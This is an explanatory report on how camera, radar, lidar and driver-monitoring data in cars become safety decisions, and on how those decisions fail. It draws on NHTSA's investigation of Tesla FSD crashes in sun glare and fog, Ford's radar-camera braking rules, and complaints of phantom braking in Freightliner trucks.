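# Reliability of Camera, Audio and Biometric Data in Safety-Critical Vehicle AI

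## How a car's sensor data becomes a safety decision

Many new cars carry sensors and software that take over or check tasks drivers once performed alone, such as braking for an obstacle, holding a lane, keeping a distance and staying awake. Some sensors point at the road and others at the driver. Their raw readings, before the software interprets them, are called the *input*. The software turns this input into estimates, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or the direction of the driver's gaze, and uses the estimates to warn the driver, brake or steer. A decision can go wrong because the input was poor, but it can also go wrong when the input was excellent. For example, a sharp picture of a driver's open eyes does not show whether the driver has noticed the stopped car ahead.

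### What each sensor measures

A camera collects light that the scene gives off or reflects. A lens focuses the light through a mosaic of colour filters onto an image sensor, which converts it into electrical signals, and a processor assembles those into a picture. *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) calls cameras passive sensors because they depend on whatever light there is, and their images get much worse at night and in fog or rain. A camera image shows colour, shape and lettering in detail but contains no distances, so software has to work those out from geometry.

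Lidar emits its own light, firing laser pulses and timing their return. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. An echo from an object 100 metres away arrives after about two thirds of a microsecond. Many echoes together form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional map with precise positions but no colour. Fog and rain scatter the pulses, and some dark surfaces absorb them.

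Radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures the range, angle and speed of whatever reflects them. It is unaffected by darkness and only slightly affected by bad weather. However, its resolution is low, and a bridge abutment can return an echo much like that of a parked car. Microphones record rapid changes in air pressure, and software can try to pick out a siren outside or a spoken command inside from the recording.

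The usual sensor for watching the driver is a near-infrared camera. According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), such cameras work with small lamps or lasers that flash at 850 to 940 nanometres in time with the shutter. The flashes are invisible to people in the cabin and give the camera a usable image in a dark or sunlit car. A torque sensor in the steering measures the twisting force on the wheel, which carmakers use as a sign that hands are on it. Breath sensors estimate alcohol from exhaled air, and touch sensors estimate it through the skin of a fingertip.

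An ordinary car carries several kinds of sensor. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E has five radars, a camera behind the windshield, a driver-facing camera on the steering column, a torque sensor and satellite positioning with detailed maps. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists this equipment. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

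*Sensor fusion* combines data from several sensors into one estimate. It is useful because the sensors have different weaknesses. Lidar measures the depth that a camera image lacks, and a camera captures the colour and texture that lidar lacks. Radar keeps working in rain, fog and snow but has too little resolution to classify objects in detail, as the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes. If a sensor's data deteriorate, fusion software can give them less weight and rely more on the other sensors. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that fusion can hide a bad sensor without identifying which one it is or what is wrong with it, so the car drives on with less redundancy than its driver supposes. Fusion software also needs a rule for when sensors disagree, such as when radar detects an object and the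 camera does not.

### Who is driving

How much a sensor error matters depends on who is supposed to catch it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels describe the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in town. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

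The most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, or *partial automation*, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises this as "You drive, you monitor." From Level 3 upwards the car has an *automated driving system*, which ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines as hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. At Levels 3 and 4 the system does this only within its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and light for which its makers built it, such as dense motorway traffic. A Level 3 car may still ask its user to take over, but a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe state.

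Partial automation is far more common than higher levels of automation. The NTSB cites a study of nine carmakers, not including Tesla, in which 54% of model-year 2023 vehicles had lane centring, which makes a Level 2 system when combined with adaptive cruise control. In July 2026, China's industry ministry put the share of passenger cars with Level 2 systems at 70.5%, as Global Times reported in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The ministry had granted its first permits for Level 3 cars only the previous December, for two models on designated roads.

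In all those Level 2 cars, the driver is the fallback. The NTSB calls this driver an "automation monitor", who must be ready at any moment for a hazard that the system fails to recognise, and it cites decades of research showing that people are bad at this kind of watching. SAE International assigns roles by the system's design, not the driver's conduct, so a driver who stops monitoring still has the role of driver. This keeps responsibility clear but doesn't return the driver's attention to the road. That is the job of the *driver monitoring system*, the sensors and software that estimate the driver's attention or condition. Suppose the radar and the forward camera both fail to register a stopped car. An attentive driver brakes. If the driver is looking elsewhere, a warning from the monitoring system is the last thing that could make them brake, so a false reading of the driver is then as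 dangerous as a false reading of the road.

At Level 3, the driver may look away but must be able to take back control, which changes what the car needs to monitor. *Pioneering In-Cabin Monitoring*, a survey from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, lists European requirements for Level 3 systems. Under these requirements, the car should check that the driver is present, awake and capable, and allow at least 10 seconds for the handover, or 15 if the driver is holding something.

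### From infrared image to no warning

In Ford's system, the path from signal to action starts with the near-infrared camera on the steering column, which outputs a grid of brightness values. Software locates the face and eyes in the image and calculates angles. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study with a similar camera, recorded head tilt and turn in degrees, eyelid opening in millimetres, and horizontal and vertical gaze angles from images taken 60 times a second.

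The software next matches the gaze angle to a zone of the cabin. Ford divides the driver's surroundings into the windshield, the instrument cluster, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells, and counts only gaze at the windshield as attentive. The software classes the driver as attentive and gives no warning until the gaze has stayed outside the windshield zone for more than five continuous seconds. It then classes the driver as distracted and shows a warning on the instrument display, sometimes with a chime. Later warnings use a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still does not look up, the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

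Each step from measurement to conclusion adds an assumption. A camera may measure that the driver's eyes point four degrees left of centre. Concluding that the driver is looking at the road assumes that nothing blocks their view, and concluding that the driver is attentive also assumes that they take in what they see. *Validity* is how well a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it, and it can be low even if the camera measures the angle to a fraction of a degree.

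In Ford's design, a forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would watch the road 4% of the time and could go without a warning indefinitely. According to Fraunhofer IOSB, European rules require a car to warn the driver after 3.5 seconds of looking away at speeds above 50 km/h, and after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. A four-second look at the central screen on a motorway would therefore trigger a warning under the European rules but not in Ford's design.

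### Four ways the chain breaks

Possenti and colleagues classify sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. To judge a safety decision, it is more useful to ask what input the software had. That input can be missing, degraded, clear but misleading, or correct but misinterpreted.

Input is *missing* when a sensor or its cable fails and no data arrive. This is the easiest failure to detect, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires drowsiness warning systems to signal electrically detectable faults without delay. The failure becomes dangerous when software treats a missing report as a report that no object is present.

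*Degraded* input still arrives but carries too little information for the task, as when low sun washes out an image or dust covers a lens. Often no part has broken, so engineers handle these cases under a separate safety standard from malfunctions. The remedy is *degradation detection*, software that judges whether a sensor can still do its job and, if not, warns the driver or hands over control. This is harder to build than a check for a dead cable, since a grey image may show fog or a grey wall. The Commission's drowsiness rule requires a failure signal when a sensor is blocked, but exempts temporary blocking "such as caused by sun glare". A car that judges drowsiness from its position between the lane markings may therefore lose the markings in glare without having to tell the driver.

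*Misleading* input produces a false estimate even though the signal is strong. Radar waves that bounce off a barrier before they reach a vehicle produce a "ghost target", an apparent object where there is none. Vibration or heat can shift a camera in its mount. If the camera turns by one degree, an object 100 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres to the side of its true position, roughly half a lane, though the picture stays sharp. An image quality check would miss this error, but a comparison with another sensor might catch it.

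Input is *correct but misinterpreted* when the estimate is accurate but the conclusion does not follow from it. *EyeCue* (2026) gives the standard example, cognitive distraction, in which drivers keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something unrelated to driving. Halin and colleagues measured its effect on gaze in 29 participants, who drove a simulator with and without doing spoken sums such as 83 + 42. Participants looked at the centre of the road 73.3% of the time with the arithmetic and 76.1% without it. The difference is statistically significant but of little use for judging one driver, because the standard deviation was 12.8 points in both conditions. The difference associated with adaptive cruise control was larger, with 71.9% when it was off and 75.8% when it was on. A better camera would not help here, because the gaze estimates were already accurate.

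Steering torque is also an unreliable measure of attention. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, and a weight hung from the rim produces torque with no hand at all. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety includes that trick in its tests, and the NTSB has pressed six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better measure.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

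To measure how often a system is wrong, testers need *ground truth*, a reference answer against which to score its output. They can get this for a distance by measuring it with a better instrument, but no instrument measures attention or sleepiness directly. The European Commission's reference for drowsiness is a nine-point scale, applied to human test participants, that runs from "extremely alert" to "fighting sleep". Halin and colleagues created their own ground truth for distraction by giving participants sums to do. Participants' gaze narrowed towards the road centre while they were calculating and spread out in the pauses between sums. The overall drop in road-centre gaze came from the pauses, so whether the pauses count as distraction changes what a detector should look for.

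Evaluators score a system by comparing its detections with the ground truth. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system detects, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A *miss* is a real case that the system fails to detect. A *false alarm* is a harmless case that it flags. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 occasions on which a driver looked away from the road. Reviewers judged 100 of these to be real distraction and 900 to be harmless, such as a long look into a side street, so the *base rate* of distraction is 10%.

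| Warning after | Distracted, warning | Distracted, no warning (miss) | Harmless, warning (false alarm) | Harmless, no warning | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 95% | 80% |
| 3.5 seconds | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 seconds | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 60% | 99% |

All three rows use the same camera and software and differ only in the time threshold. Harmless looks tend to be shorter than distracted ones, but the two overlap, so any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some looks. Lengthening the threshold cuts false alarms from 180 to 9 but raises misses from 5 to 40. To reduce both errors at once, engineers need a more accurate measurement or one more closely related to distraction. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the rarer the condition, the larger the share of warnings that are false.

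The threshold for acting depends on the consequences of each type of error. An unnecessary chime is an annoyance, while unnecessary emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash. Ford's forward collision warning can therefore act on radar alone if the object is moving, whereas its automatic braking requires high confidence from radar and camera together. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that this was to avoid sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge abutments. This choice reduces false alarms but leaves the driver to brake for the stopped vehicles that the system ignores.

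The annex to the European distraction-warning rule, published by the Council of the European Union, requires carmakers to minimise false positives in real driving. Repeated false warnings are uncomfortable, and they are also likely to make drivers switch warnings off. The Commission lets carmakers offer that option for drowsiness warnings, lasting until the next start of the car.

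## Road cameras in glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation

Since October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA has been investigating why Tesla cars crashed in sun glare, fog and airborne dust while Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's most advanced driver assistance system, was steering. Despite the name, Tesla labels FSD partial automation, so the driver must watch the road throughout. FSD relies on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust degrade the camera images, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's software detects this too late or not at all.

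### How a car disappears from an image

Each pixel of an image sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure, up to a fixed limit. At that limit the pixel is saturated, and more light doesn't change its reading. When low sun saturates part of the picture, a white van and the bright sky behind it get the same reading there, and no later processing can separate them. A shorter exposure keeps the sky below the limit, but the pixels may then collect so little light from the shaded rear of a car that it can't be distinguished from the sensor's noise.

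Glare also degrades the parts of an image that don't saturate, because a dirty windshield and reflections inside the lens scatter sunlight over the whole image. Suppose a pixel on a dark car collects 100 photons and a pixel on the road beside it collects 200. If scattered light adds 1,800 photons to each, the counts become 1,900 and 2,000, and the contrast drops from 50% to 5%. Software can subtract the average added light but not its random variation. Photon counts fluctuate by about the square root of their value, so the road's count varies by about 14 without the scattered light and about 45 with it. The 100-photon difference between car and road is therefore about seven times the fluctuation without scattered light, but only about twice with it. Software can average out noise over the many pixels of a nearby car, but a distant car covers few pixels, so it disappears first.

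Fog scatters light out of the path between an object and the camera, and scatters daylight into it. An object's contrast falls exponentially with distance, C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd), where C₀ is the contrast at close range and β increases with the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, 22% of the contrast remains at 50 metres, 5% at 100 metres and 1% at 150 metres.

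Airborne dust has a similar effect but often drifts across the road in plumes, so a car at motorway speed may lose most of its view within a second or two. Dirt or moisture on the camera blurs near and far objects alike. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article by Electrek, a news site openly critical of the company, describes condensation between the lens and its outer cover that Tesla's software sometimes fails to detect.

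### Why software can fail to notice

Object detection software lists the objects it finds evidence of in an image. The list is empty when the road is empty, but also when glare hides a stopped car, so the software that sets the car's speed gets the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, the car also needs to estimate whether the image would show a vehicle 100 metres ahead if one were there.

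Software can make that estimate by counting saturated pixels, measuring the sharpness of the picture, or checking how far ahead it still finds lane markings. It can also apply a classifier, a program trained on images that people have labelled as foggy, dusty or clear. All of these methods can be wrong. Grey asphalt under an overcast sky has little contrast even when the air is clear, and software loses sight of worn lane markings at a short distance in any weather.

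A different kind of sensor, such as radar, provides an independent check on the cameras. If the radar picks up an echo where the camera software finds nothing, one of them is probably wrong. In a car with only cameras, the software has to judge image quality from the images themselves.

### Tesla drops radar

Tesla removed the front radar from its new cars in May 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances, in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* adds that an update switched off the radar in older Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the first phase of the agency's investigation, reports that Tesla called the new approach Tesla Vision. As Tesla began the change,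 it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to the same summary.

### The Arizona crash and the first questions

On 28 November 2023, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed Johna Story, 71, at high speed near Rimrock, Arizona. Cars had already crashed there in blinding sun glare, and Story had stepped onto the highway to help direct traffic around them, Transport Topics reports in *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. The Tesla's video shows direct sunlight on the horizon obscuring the road, according to Carscoops. Because other cars had crashed in the same glare, the collision alone doesn't prove that a camera did worse than a human eye would have.

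NHTSA requires all carmakers to report such crashes, as Fortune (2024) explains. Tesla reported this one on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and the next day began developing an update to its degradation detection. (Late reports from Tesla later became the subject of a separate query, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).)

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. One killed Story, and another involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. Investigators planned to assess how well FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla's updates had changed.

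Three weeks later, in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla how many visibility alerts each car had issued before its crash and how long before the crash the last alert came. It also asked which alerts had been visual, which had also made a sound, and which had never reached the driver. The request excluded conditions that a car can correct itself, such as rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. The agency was also concerned that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for FSD. At higher levels of automation, the system's operational design domain would determine those conditions.

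The public cannot check Tesla's answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use it and that "nefarious actors" could smear the brand. A later reply, from summer 2025, is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

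### Nine crashes

On 18 March 2026 the agency closed PE24031 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that ends in either closure or pressure for a recall. The new analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

By then the investigation had grown from four crashes to nine, one of them fatal and one with an injury. NHTSA learned of seven through mandatory crash reports or the press and two from the manufacturer. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each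 of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it.

Software has more information about a vehicle it has lost track of than about one it never detected. If a car it was tracking two seconds ago disappears in glare, the software has a reason to slow down until the space is visibly clear. Without that earlier detection, the only sign of danger is poor image quality.

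Tesla's own analysis found that the update it began in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had carried it at the time, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Tesla expected no effect in the other six. In the opening summary of the engineering analysis, NHTSA faults the detection system both as first deployed and as later updated. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

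NHTSA narrowed the alleged defect between the two phases. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and by 2026 a failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. Under the narrower definition, the defect is the software's failure to recognise that a camera is performing poorly in fog, rather than the poor performance itself.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give an error rate, because they include only misses and late warnings. Cases where a timely warning led the driver to brake and avoid a crash are absent. The number of misses is also uncertain. Tesla described limits in its internal data and labelling that kept it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. For example, a search for fog crashes will not find one that nobody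 labelled as happening in fog.

### How early a warning has to come

If a driver travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning about a stopped vehicle they had not noticed, the car covers 47 metres before the brakes engage. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², then takes v²/2a = 31.3²/14, or 70 metres. The car therefore needs about 117 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 3.7 seconds at constant speed, so a warning that comes less than 3.7 seconds before impact is too late for the driver to stop.

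If the warning comes 2 seconds before impact, the car is 63 metres from the obstacle. It travels 47 metres while the driver reacts, leaving 16 for braking, and hits the obstacle at 62 mph with over three quarters of its kinetic energy remaining.

| Warning before impact | Distance to obstacle | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 47 m | 0 m | 70 mph |
| 2 seconds | 63 m | 16 m | 62 mph |
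| 2.5 seconds | 78 m | 31 m | 52 mph |
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 47 m | 40 mph |
| 3.7 seconds | 117 m | 70 m | car stops just short |

On wet roads, which often accompany fog, a driver decelerating at 4 m/s² would need 169 metres, or 5.4 seconds of warning, to stop. A driver who takes 3 seconds to react needs 5.2 seconds even on a dry road, and slow reactions are plausible when FSD is steering. CNA reported in September 2026 on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Drivers need less warning when the obstacle is moving. If the vehicle ahead is doing 50 mph, a warning 2.1 seconds before impact is enough for the driver to match its speed.

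NHTSA has not published how many seconds of warning the nine drivers got, only that they were alerted immediately before the crash or not at all. It asked Tesla about these delays again on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests. NHTSA requested the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition until the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from first detection until an alert, and from the alert until the system disengages. Any delay before the alert uses up part of the 3.7 seconds.

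In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a camera may not pick out a stopped car 117 metres away, however good the software is. The car therefore has to warn or slow down whenever its view is shorter than its stopping distance, whether or not anything is in the way. With a usable view of 50 metres, the same reaction time and dry-road braking allow a speed of about 40 mph. Drivers are supposed to follow the same rule. The blog post *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona* calls sun glare more of an excuse than anything else, because a person or system that can't see must slow down.

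In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any study of whether drivers still noticed the alert. A driver looking at the scenery can miss a silent yellow message at first and so take longer to react.

The agency also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether misses had risen as a result. A higher threshold for reacting to mist would cut false alarms but also delay the reaction to fog. In its letter, NHTSA treats two of Tesla's systems, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", as trained classifiers, and requests their thresholds and their counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses. With those counts, NHTSA could calculate the systems' sensitivity and specificity, which it cannot do from crash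 reports.

### The argument over cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the removal of radar in a public post quoted by Jalopnik. He argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to drive too. He also said Tesla's camera software had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it added more error than information. In private messages to the editor of Electrek, Musk wrote that pure vision would be safer than vision plus radar. He conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the choice.

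Musk concludes too much from the comparison with human eyes. It suggests that cameras can be enough where people see well, but people also crash in glare and fog, and a car that only matched human vision would still be at risk in those conditions. A driver dazzled by the sun can lower a visor, lean sideways or slow down, whereas a fixed camera depends on software to respond.

The signal-to-noise argument is stronger, since software that acts on every echo from an ordinary car radar brakes for bridges. In principle, extra data cannot make an estimate worse, because perfect software would give a useless sensor no weight. Real software has to estimate the weights, and bad weights can make two sensors less accurate than one.

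However, how much weight the software should give radar depends on the conditions. On a clear day it should rely almost entirely on the camera, but in dense fog the camera contributes almost nothing and even a coarse radar echo is valuable. Musk could therefore be right about the average drive but wrong about the nine crashes. A car with radar would still need degradation detection, because the software has to recognise when the camera has failed before it can shift weight to radar. Radar would, however, supply evidence that doesn't depend on the image.

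Radar works much better than cameras in fog because its wavelength is far larger than the fog droplets, which are typically around 10 to 20 micrometres across. A 77-gigahertz radar wave is 3.9 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a droplet, and passes through fog with little loss. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre, and the droplets scatter it strongly. They also scatter lidar pulses, which have wavelengths close to those of visible light and must cross the fog twice. With a visibility of 100 metres, only about 0.25% of a pulse's light would survive the trip to an object 100 metres away and back, not counting the light that the object fails to return. In sun glare, radar and lidar both have an advantage over cameras because they emit their own signal, although sunlight adds noise to a lidar's detector.

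These calculations compare the physics of the sensors but not the performance of finished cars. To assess that performance, NHTSA would need the figures it requested in July 2026, five years after Tesla began to remove radar. It asked for the greatest distances at which FSD's sensors can detect an object and the system can classify it, and how accurately the system measures the object's relative speed, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

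In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company submitted during the first phase. Its contents are secret. Electrek infers from the title, which is weak evidence, that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. NHTSA, which has the document, describes it more cautiously as apparently relevant to design changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek argues that if Tesla knew radar would have caught the obstacles in these crashes, the agency could treat the removal of radar as a known safety defect.

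The investigation also covers drivers' expectations. The agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post whose video described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes either statement has less reason to take over when visibility drops.

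### "Direct photon counting"

According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the camera's degradation in glare. The agency had no technical description of it and asked for one in July 2026.

The phrase may mean that Tesla's neural network reads the sensor's raw values instead of a picture processed for human viewers. Ordinary processing reduces the sensor's range to far fewer brightness levels. If it compresses 4,096 levels evenly into 256, differences smaller than 16 counts can vanish, and those may be the faint differences between a car and the glare around it. Raw values would preserve these differences, which could reduce the effect of glare. They would not eliminate it, because they cannot restore a saturated pixel, whose raw value is also the maximum, or remove the random fluctuation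 that stray sunlight adds. They also cannot restore contrast that fog destroys before the light reaches the lens. A sensor with a higher saturation limit would help with glare in a way that software cannot.

Tesla executives said on an earnings call in April 2026 that the company had also changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the visibility problem, according to Transport Topics. NHTSA wants to know which hardware and software versions have photon counting, what tests Tesla ran in reduced visibility, and whether photon counting would have improved detection in each of the crashes. It also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its failsafe classifiers when it developed or deployed photon counting. A network that can extract more from a bad image could justify a later warning, but if the gain is smaller than Tesla believes, the delay would leave drivers with even less time.

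### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Six days earlier, NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to provide eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla had said it needed more time to locate and compile the material. It has settled, on undisclosed terms, the lawsuit that Story's daughter brought over the Arizona crash.

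Tesla is still changing the software under investigation, and began rolling out FSD version 15 to selected users in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla promises a new image-processing network, a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. The 25-fold figure covers driving in general, so it doesn't measure how FSD now performs in glare or fog.

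By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. According to Electrek, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027. The analysis usually includes technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers' cars, many of which still carry radar.

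## When two sources disagree: emergency braking and speed limits

Engineers have to decide how a car will handle conflicts between sources before anyone drives it. The choice has serious consequences for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a driver has not reacted to an obstacle. A miss can lead to a crash at full speed, while a false alarm can cause a sudden stop in front of following traffic. The stakes are lower for speed limits, where a car may read one number from a sign and another from its map.

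### A stopped car at night

Radar uses the change in frequency of an object's echo to measure how fast the object is getting closer. If a car doing 70 mph follows one doing 50, its radar measures a closing speed of 20 mph. Bridges, signs and barriers close at 70 mph, so software can easily separate the car ahead from them. A stopped car also closes at 70 mph, so software can't separate it from them by closing speed alone.

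The software has to use the direction of a radar echo to tell a stopped car from a bridge, but a car radar measures direction coarsely. From 100 metres away, a sign five metres above the road is less than three degrees higher than a car beneath it, and a vehicle on the shoulder is about two degrees to the side of one in the lane. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only radar has detected.

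Camera software can recognise a car and place it in a lane, but has to work out the closing speed from how quickly the car grows in the picture. At 100 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about one degree, or some 21 pixels for a camera with 20 pixels per degree. If the vehicle carrying the camera is travelling at 72 mph, a stopped car at that distance grows by about 0.7 pixels in a tenth of a second, while one moving ahead at 50 mph grows by 0.2. The software needs several images to tell these apart. At night it may have little more than two red lamps to measure, which look the same on a moving car and a stopped one. Ford's owner's manual warns of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights".

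### Why Ford requires both sensors

The table below uses invented counts for a million harmless stationary objects, such as signs and bridges, and 100 cars stopped in the lane. The radar software flags 90% of the stopped cars and 1% of the harmless objects. The camera software flags 70% and 0.5%, and its errors are unrelated to the radar's.

| The car brakes if an object is flagged by | Stopped cars detected | Misses | False alarms |
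|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 90 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Camera alone | 70 | 30 | 5,000 |
| Either one | 97 | 3 | 14,950 |
| Both together | 63 | 37 | 50 |

With the "either one" rule, the car would brake for 154 harmless objects for every stopped car, and few people would buy it. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts the false alarms to 50 but misses more stopped cars than either sensor would alone. It misses even more in the dark. If the camera software detects only 30% of stopped cars at night, the combined rule catches 27 of 100, and even a perfect radar would raise that only to 30.

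Ford requires radar and camera data to agree before emergency braking. The fusion software in the Mustang Mach-E rates its confidence in a detected object from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar and camera systems, its own or its competitors', to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

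In a fatal crash in Philadelphia, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped car at 72 mph. The camera software registered no threat at any point. The fusion software reported no vehicle ahead from 1.6 seconds before impact until 0.4 seconds before, when it reported a stationary vehicle 15 metres away with a confidence of 0. The NTSB concluded that this detection most likely came from radar alone. The camera had reported no blockage, and an image saved one second before impact shows the stopped car about 100 feet ahead. Investigators could make out the car in that image, though they knew where to look.

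A lower confidence threshold would have changed little at that point. Full braking for 0.4 seconds reduces speed by at most 9 mph, so the impact would still have been at more than 60 mph. The software would have needed to identify the stopped car more than a second earlier.

Ford's adaptive cruise control is even stricter. Above 65 mph, it ignores vehicles that it has never detected moving. Ford ties this rule to speed because higher speeds require detection at longer range, where the software is more likely to select the wrong object. Below 65 mph, the car can slow for a stopped vehicle, but only if detection confidence is high enough. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit.

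The hands-free mode nevertheless works up to 80 mph, and the mode that requires hands on the wheel works up to 113 mph. Above 65 mph, only emergency braking or the driver can stop the car for a stationary vehicle, and the driver can switch off emergency braking without losing partial automation. The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to stay on whenever partial automation is running.

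### Braking for nothing

In May 2023 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Freightliner Cascadia trucks after 18 complaints that the trucks had braked with no obstacle present. Trucking Dive reported that some drivers said this happened as they approached bridges and overhead signs. According to Jalopnik's *The Feds Are Investigating Freightliner Trucks Over Phantom Braking*, a Cascadia in the agency's test made a full emergency stop for a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over holes. Daimler Trucks, the manufacturer, said such a plate is not a hazard that would trigger the system.

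NHTSA had no crash reports at the time. When it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 23 October 2025, its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* listed 347 reports among an estimated 250,000 trucks, including 24 crashes and 13 incidents with injuries. The document also listed one fatal incident but counted no deaths, and it did not explain the inconsistency.

Most of the increase came from Daimler's files, which held 345 of the reports. The regulator had received only 32 directly, less than a tenth of the known cases. As with the nine Tesla crashes, these counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody has published how far the trucks drove or how often they braked correctly.

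These trucks are fitted with one of two braking systems, and Wabco OnGuard has the lower rate of claims, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*. Design therefore seems to matter, unless the two groups of trucks do different work. NHTSA was still requesting data from Daimler in April 2026, in its *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

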